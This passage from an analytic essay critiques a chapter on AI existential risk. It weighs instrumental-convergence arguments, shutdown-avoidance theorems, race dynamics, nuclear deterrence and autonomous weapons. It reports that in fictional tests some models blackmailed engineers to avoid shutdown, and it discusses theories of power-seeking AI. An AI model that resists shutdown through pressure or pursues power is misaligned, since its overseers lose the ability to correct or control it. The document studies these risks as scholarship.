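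These results only partly settle the chapter's doubt. Kutasov and colleagues mostly blame gaps in Claude's safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chat and didn't cover tasks where the model acts on its own. The vacuum robot had a different fault, a badly chosen score. But the results do show that good behaviour in one setting is weak evidence of good behaviour in another, even in a model that can explain what good behaviour is.

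### From strange goals to harmful ones

A system whose goals differ from ours could still be harmless. For example, its only goal might be to count grains of sand, and people could let it do that. Vold and Harris therefore need P4. They support it with the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that almost any intelligent system is likely to adopt certain intermediate goals.

Their main example is acquiring resources. Omohundro argues that all computation and physical action uses space, time, matter and energy, so having more of these helps with almost any goal. Bostrom illustrates the danger with a superintelligent system whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. With enough power over the physical world, it would take the resources people need to survive and use them for paperclips, even though harming people is not its goal. Even the sand-counter might try to acquire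 more sand and computers.

P4 describes the shared intermediate goals as "inimical to human interests", which the convergence thesis alone does not imply. A system could acquire resources by buying a second computer, and it could improve itself without hurting anybody. For P4 to be true, systems must be likely to pursue these goals in ways or amounts that harm people.

Thorstad separates three claims that writers on the subject often run together:

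- Goal Realization: certain things, such as power, would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they are likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Similarly, an agent with several goals may not sacrifice all the others for more power. Most defences of the convergence thesis establish that power would be useful for many goals, but an argument for existential catastrophe must show that an agent would pursue power at the expense of its other goals.

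### Do random goals lead to the same behaviour?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow tests the convergence thesis with decision theory. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are a random sample from all possible desires, and asks which choices she is more likely to make than chance would suggest. In a one-off choice between two acts, she is equally likely to choose either, because for every set of desires that favours one act, an equally probable set favours the other.

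This result is limited, because resources are mainly useful for later decisions. Gallow also considers sequences of choices, where he does find a bias towards keeping options open. Suppose Sia must take exactly one of ten prizes. She is offered them one at a time and knows in advance what they all are. If her desires are random, she will like a later prize better than the first nine times out of ten, and so she will wait.

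In another of Gallow's games, Sia can choose a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which gives her the same choice again if she survives. The bias towards having more choices later makes her more likely to play roulette, even though it could kill her. Gallow also finds biases towards acts that leave less to chance and towards preserving one's desires, but none towards survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources. He concludes that the convergence thesis is "mostly false" with some "grains of truth".

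Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rational agents have no general need to preserve their goals. On their account, an agent is irrational if it fails to take a necessary means to a goal it has. An agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so abandoning it is not irrational in this sense. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of the paper thought this was only a debate over words.

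The argument has substance, but it is about whether changing goals is irrational, while P4 is about what systems are likely to do. A system that cares how many paperclips will ever exist can foresee that a new goal would mean fewer paperclips, and act on this while it still has the old goal. In any case, Southan and colleagues directly target goal preservation, so their argument does not remove the paperclip machine's reason to acquire resources.

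### When power is worth pursuing

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the thesis. He treats power as the ability to bring about a wide range of lotteries, where a lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Let *L*(*s*) be the set of lotteries an agent can bring about from situation *s*. Then *s* gives it more power than situation *t* if

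*L*(*t*) ⊂ *L*(*s*)

In other words, the agent can do everything from *s* that it could do from *t*, and more. Tarsney proves that an agent with random goals is more likely to choose *s*, because its favourite lottery in *L*(*t*) is also available from *s*, and for some goals one of the extra lotteries will be better.

Real choices rarely look like this, because most options open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of situations and still predict which one a random agent will tend to prefer. An agent that is content with most outcomes wants protection from the few bad ones, while an agent that is hard to please wants a better chance of the few good ones. This problem mostly disappears if an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, which would help with almost any goal.

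Tarsney adds that power is not always a contest. If friends are ordering a pizza and each would go along with anyone's suggestion, each has complete power over the toppings. Power becomes at least partly a contest when agents want different things and will not give way. An uncontrollable system whose goals conflict with human goals would probably be in that position, so his work gives some support to the words "inimical to human interests".

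A theorem by the AI researcher Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) seems to offer stronger support for the threat. They show that, for most ways of assigning rewards to outcomes, an ideal agent will tend to avoid being switched off, because it would then have no further options. They conjecture that such agents would also gather resources at others' expense. Thorstad objects that the theorem depends on how one counts options. If designers replaced the "off" state with a huge network of harmless states, in which the agent counted sheep and from which it could never leave, the same reasoning implies that most agents would choose to count sheep. Either this would work, and the danger is easy to remove, or the number of options is a poor guide to behaviour.

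Thorstad also thinks the theorem has little bearing on systems that learn their values. Someone who would rather help an old woman across the street than rob her does not become more dangerous because there are also ways to blackmail or murder her. He concludes that the leading arguments do not establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, though he does not claim to have shown that it is false.

These criticisms leave P4 poorly supported as a claim about AI systems in general. It is more plausible for the systems C2 describes, at least if they have a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense. A system that could take over the world has nearly absolute power within reach, and Tarsney thinks convergence is most predictive in such cases. On the chapter's weaker definition, a system could have a decisive advantage and still have little chance of gaining such power.

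### How probable is it?

P4 is stronger than C3 requires, since one dangerous system would be enough even if most were harmless. Gallow's and Thorstad's criticisms therefore do not refute C3. They matter more for how much anyone should worry about it.

Vold and Harris call the risk very improbable and add that it depends on assumptions about an advanced system's motivations and its power to change the world. But such a risk is improbable only if the assumptions are improbable, and Vold and Harris do not estimate how likely they are.

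In a 2021 report on AI systems that seek power, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divided the route to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier steps had happened.

| Step | Carlsmith's estimate in 2021 |
|---|---|
| Powerful AI agents become possible and affordable to build | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Aligned agents are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
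| Some misaligned agents seek power over people in high-impact ways | 65% |
| The problem grows until humanity is fully disempowered | 40% |
| This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six figures gives about 5 per cent. In 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. The figures are now mainly of historical interest, and they were always personal judgments. They are useful because a critic can say which one is wrong and work out how much that changes the total. If the first two steps were certain, for example, the original total would rise to about 10 per cent. A reader persuaded by Thorstad would lower the figures for seeking power and for full disempowerment, and the total would fall in proportion.

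Carlsmith's total is hard to call very low. Häggström, who puts the risk from AI over the next hundred years at around 10 per cent, warns that people tend to take "nonzero" to mean "very small". A proof that something is possible can likewise mislead people into thinking it is very unlikely.

### Is the risk only indirect?

Vold and Harris also conclude that the control problem argument supports only an indirect risk, because no AI system in their scenarios directly eliminates the whole population. This is hard to reconcile with one of those scenarios, in which Russell imagines that people ask a machine to reverse ocean acidification. The machine develops a catalyst that restores the water's chemistry, but the reaction uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, and everyone slowly suffocates.

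Vold and Harris give a deadly toxin that spreads through the atmosphere as an example of a direct risk. A loss of oxygen reaches everyone the same way, and it kills without an intermediate step such as famine or war. It doesn't matter that the deaths are slow and unintended, because the distinction between direct and indirect risks depends on how people die. Vold and Harris could reply that air without enough oxygen is a ruined habitat, which they count as an indirect cause, but then poisoned air should count as one too.

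Russell's numbers are doubtful, because sea-level air with a quarter less oxygen would have about as much as the air in Bogotá, where millions of people live. But a larger loss would be deadly and would still be a direct risk, so the argument does not show that an uncontrolled system could cause extinction only indirectly.

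## AI races, nuclear deterrence and weapons

People could lose control of an AI system even if only one company in the world were building them, but Vold and Harris think the competition among many companies and several states creates further dangers. Developers might neglect safety to stay ahead, and talk of a race might provoke a war. Vold and Harris also consider whether AI could undermine nuclear deterrence. They call all three risks indirect.

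### Cutting corners on safety

The chapter draws mostly on Bostrom to explain why AI developers might neglect safety. Engineers may have to design a control mechanism for one particular AI system, and may be unable to add it until the system is well advanced. They would then have to pause for the safety work while their competitors carried on. A safe system might also run more slowly than an unsafe one, or be able to do less. In a close race, a developer that pauses or accepts such a handicap will probably lose its lead. Each developer therefore has a reason to spend as little as possible on safety, which Bostrom calls a "risk-race to the bottom".

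An example with invented figures shows how this could happen even if everyone involved understands the danger. Two laboratories, A and B, can each pause for safety work or race ahead. Winning is worth 10, coming second is worth nothing, and each loses 10 if there is a catastrophe.

- If both pause, there is no catastrophe and each has an even chance of winning, so each expects 5.
- If only one races, it wins unless there is a catastrophe, which has a 20 per cent chance. It expects 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6, and its rival expects −2.
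- If both race, the chance of catastrophe rises to 30 per cent, and each has a 35 per cent chance of winning. Each expects 0.35 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 0.5.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A: 5, B: 5 | A: −2, B: 6 |
| **A races** | A: 6, B: −2 | A: 0.5, B: 0.5 |

A does better by racing if B pauses (a payoff of 6 rather than 5) and also if B races (0.5 rather than −2). The same is true for B. So both race, although both would do better if they both paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

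Bostrom points out that a developer with a large lead is under less pressure because it can take safety measures without being overtaken. If the safety work takes six months and A is a year ahead, A can pause to do it and still finish first with a safe system. If only the first system to be finished can cause a catastrophe, A's expected value is 10 if it pauses and at most 6 if it races.

The result also depends on how bad the catastrophe is. If each laboratory lost 20 in a catastrophe, a lone racer's expected payoff would be only 4, so each would rather pause if the other did. But if A expected B to race, A would race too, because its expected payoff would be −2.5 from racing and −4 from pausing. This is a stag hunt, a game in which cooperation is stable once each side trusts the other to cooperate. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, argues that the real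 race may well have this structure. In the post's model, someone who thinks catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good should prefer a mutual halt if the chance of catastrophe is above 10 per cent. The difficulty would be verifying that the other side had stopped.

*Against racing to AGI*, a paper co-written by Leonard Dung, argues that racing is not even in the interest of the powerful nations that might do it. It argues that those who favour racing underestimate the risks, overestimate what the winner would gain and neglect the alternatives. In the example, reducing the prize from 10 to 6 turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

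*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) uses a more realistic model, in which many firms each divide limited resources between speed and safety. The firms are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems at or above the human level across a wide range of cognitive tasks. If more firms share the same total resources, they devote more of those resources to speed, and AGI is more likely to be disastrous when it arrives. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in an account from UChicago Harris (2026), her school of public policy, that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. A laboratory that accepts a payoff of −2.5 from racing because pausing would bring −4 is reasoning in the same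 way.

The model also suggests that restricting computing power would not always make AI safer. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but when there are few firms, it can also reduce the danger, because they have enough to spend on safety as well as speed. These results depend on the model's assumptions, including that being first is enormously valuable, but they support Bostrom's view that it matters how close the race is.

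Vold and Harris say that neglecting safety would "certainly not directly" pose an existential risk. They worry that hurried developers would leave out precautions against an intelligence explosion, such as Chalmers's motivational obstacles. Competition would reduce safety work, which could lead to a system nobody can control and perhaps to extinction. The race would be an indirect cause of the deaths, but the AI system could still kill people directly. Careless work also makes it easier to lose control of less advanced systems, so this could happen without an intelligence explosion.

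### A six-week pause

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argued in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a commercial "race to the bottom" can make AI's risks more acute, and that developers must improve their models more slowly. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he wrote that Anthropic had delayed pretraining (the first main stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay was mainly to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment. No incident had prompted it. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as calling the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

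This is roughly what one would expect from Bostrom's point. A company with a lead of a few months can spend six weeks of that lead on safety, but not years. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate one. Amodei considers a general pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build AI first.

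Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on improving future ones. Häggström (2026) is scathing about this in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He had earlier compared Amodei's proposals to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and he now thinks slowing to 85 would have been a fairer comparison.

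The delay may have set Anthropic back less than it seems. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Outsiders can't easily check this, so the delay is only weak evidence that a company in a close race will sacrifice speed for safety.

Laws that bind every company would remove some of the pressure. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei wants legislation that includes audits, evaluators inside AI companies and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model can explain why a competitor would ask for such rules, which would let it be careful without falling behind. The model also implies that rivals should slow down if one firm credibly commits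 to doing so. It is too early to tell whether Anthropic's rivals will slow down.

### Could talk of a race start a war?

People may also fight because they believe they are in a race. Vold and Harris take this argument from Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who warned in 2018 that describing AI development as a race encourages competitors to see each other as threats or even enemies. A government that expects a rival to gain technological dominance through AI has a motive to attack first. A crisis could then escalate into war, perhaps nuclear war.

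Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, describe similar rhetoric in the United States. They cite an observation by the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, that people often justify the urgency of "beating" China by assuming that American AI would have better values. A sense of rivalry could also hinder cooperation between states and encourage them to invest in autonomous weapons.

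Game theory helps to show when talk of an inevitable AI race matters. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, so rhetoric changes little. In a stag hunt, each side does better by cooperating only if it expects the other to cooperate, so such talk could destroy an agreement that would otherwise have been stable.

Vold and Harris call this risk indirect because the fighting need not involve any AI systems, and they leave open whether the war would threaten humanity's existence. The risk also fits awkwardly with their interest in cases where AI is a *sine qua non*, because a war could start over an AI system that never existed if a government believed it did. Since the disaster depends on that belief, it is more a danger of international politics than of AI as a technology.

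### Nuclear deterrence

Beliefs matter just as much in nuclear deterrence. A state deters a nuclear attack if it can retaliate after suffering one, which is called a second-strike capability. Missile submarines provide this because an enemy cannot be sure of finding them all. Vold and Harris describe how AI might allow a state to track an adversary's submarines, through better surveillance, underwater drones and data analysis, and destroy them in a first strike. Even a state with purely defensive aims might then feel pressure to escalate early in a crisis, before it lost the ability to retaliate. The resulting war could lead to extinction, most plausibly through the famine that might follow a nuclear winter.

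*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* contains a simple model of this situation. If neither side strikes, each gets 0. A side that strikes first suffers retaliation and gets −2. If both strike, each gets −4, and a side that holds back while the other strikes gets −5. Let *p* be the probability that the other side is about to strike. Striking is then better than waiting if

−2(1 − *p*) − 4*p* > −5*p*

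which is true when *p* is above two thirds. Now suppose AI makes retaliation less effective, so that a lone attacker gets −1 rather than −2 and the other figures stay the same. Striking becomes the better choice when *p* is above one half. AI would also tend to raise *p*, because each side would know that the other had more to gain from striking first.

Disarming an enemy would be very difficult. Suppose a state has ten submarines and an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all ten is only about 35 per cent, and a single surviving submarine could do terrible damage. But a government might overestimate what its enemy's AI can do, and the chapter quotes the security scholar Jean-Marc Rickli's warning that such a misperception is "destabilizing in itself". This seems the more immediate danger, since it doesn't require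 the technology to work.

Experts still disagree about how far advanced AI would alter the nuclear balance. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House and RAND, 2025) discusses whether it would change that balance fundamentally or mainly put destructive capabilities within more people's reach.

This risk is indirect in both of the chapter's senses, because AI would be only one cause of the war and extinction would probably come from the war's after-effects.

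### Malicious users and autonomous weapons

A person who wants to cause a catastrophe could use AI to do it. Vold and Harris imagine someone who tells a system to launch a country's nuclear weapons or remove the oxygen from the air, or who uses AI to hack critical infrastructure. They take the threat seriously but find it theoretically straightforward, since many technologies can serve as weapons. They say much the same about malfunctions, since any technology can go wrong, and the consequences are worse if it controls weapons.

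But a familiar kind of weapon can become more dangerous if more people can make it. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen suggest that AI could help malicious people design and produce dangerous pathogens. They admitted in 2022 that this was speculative, though AI had already made great progress on the hard problem of protein folding in molecular biology. If even a tiny fraction of people would release a deadly virus, the risk depends heavily on how many people have the means to do it.

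Lethal autonomous weapons can locate, select and attack targets without human intervention. Most of the ethical debate is about whether they violate human dignity, who is responsible for what they do and whether they would spare civilians. Vold and Harris ask instead whether they could threaten humanity's existence, and consider two scenarios. In one, the weapons make war cheaper, and therefore more likely. Extinction would then require a long chain of further events, perhaps including failing states and mass murder. In the other, which they take from the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, armed drones "somehow" learn to act independently of their controllers and destroy humanity.

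They think the answer depends on what that "somehow" means. If someone hacked the drones, that would be malicious use. If the drones malfunctioned, improved themselves rapidly and developed harmful goals, that would be the control problem again. This is a good reason not to count autonomous weapons as a separate route to extinction, but they could make the other routes more dangerous. An uncontrolled system needs some way to affect the physical world, and a large arsenal of autonomous weapons would provide one.

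Governments have made slow progress on rules for these weapons. At a UN conference in Geneva in November 2026, they agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to making it binding, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). About 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The talks took place under a convention that works by consensus, so any country could block an agreement, including the major military powers, whose restraint would matter most. Activists told ABC News that armed drones able to strike independently have already appeared in some conflicts but are not yet widely used.

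### Would a murderous AI have to be conscious?

Vold and Harris doubt that an AI without something like consciousness could turn malicious and wipe out humanity to prevent interference. This doubt conflicts with their thin notion of motivation and with a remark in their account of the control problem. They say there that the argument does not assume that an AI would become "(non-consciously) motivated to harm or exterminate human beings", which suggests that they can make sense of a non-conscious motive of this kind.

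A chess program can capture a piece because the piece threatens its plan, and nobody thinks the program must be conscious to choose a move for its predicted effect. Killing people to prevent interference would require vastly greater abilities and a much richer model of the world, but it is not obvious why it would require awareness. In Anthropic's tests, which used fictional scenarios, some models blackmailed engineers to prevent a shutdown, and researchers could observe this without deciding whether the models were conscious.

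Vold and Harris could reply that killing is only "malicious" if the killer understands and intends the harm in a full human sense. That may be right about blame, but it doesn't affect whether people would survive. Better reasons to doubt the scenario are that a system might never become powerful enough, or might not pursue power so ruthlessly. Without the point about consciousness, the chapter has much less support for ranking direct extinction below indirect extinction.

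### Does "indirect" mean "less serious"?

Vold and Harris do not claim that indirect risks are unimportant, and they call the risks of autonomous weapons "extremely important". Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen give a reason why the phrase "at best indirect" should not make readers worry less. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's idea of an existential risk factor, something that may not be an existential risk itself but makes an existential catastrophe more likely or leaves people less able to respond to one. Ord's standard example is a war between great powers.

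If *F* is a risk factor and *X* an existential catastrophe, the amount that *F* adds to the total risk is

P(*F*) × [P(*X* | *F*) − P(*X* | not *F*)]

provided that *F* really causes the difference. As an invented example, suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of a great power war this century, and that the chance of existential catastrophe is 7 per cent with such a war and 2 per cent without it. The war then adds one percentage point, as much as a direct risk with a probability of 1 per cent would add to a world with no other risks.

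One factor can also contribute to several catastrophes. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen write that an AI arms race makes unsafe AI more likely and diverts resources from other dangers, while the tensions behind it could lead to nuclear or biological war. AI-driven disinformation could make people less willing to cooperate in a pandemic. But they only map possible pathways and deliberately leave out most of AI's benefits, such as its possible help in responding to these same dangers, so they don't show that AI raises the total risk.

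The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh goes further in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, arguing that many smaller harms could together cause an irreversible collapse that none of them would cause alone. Her main scenario, which doesn't require any single AI system to be very powerful, is set in 2040, after years of manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, economic disruption and rights violations. An AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Financial markets crash, and people who no longer trust their institutions or each other fail to organise a response. Regional conflicts then grow into larger wars.

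An obvious objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its future. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the COVID-19 pandemic showed when a local outbreak disrupted economies everywhere. Interconnection is a good reason to think a collapse could spread worldwide, but a much weaker reason to think nobody would recover, and the world did recover from the pandemic's economic disruption. In the formula from Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, her argument mainly supports a higher value for *g*, the probability that a catastrophe becomes global. An existential catastrophe also requires a high enough value for *e*, the probability that the survivors never recover or, on the narrow definition, that they die out.
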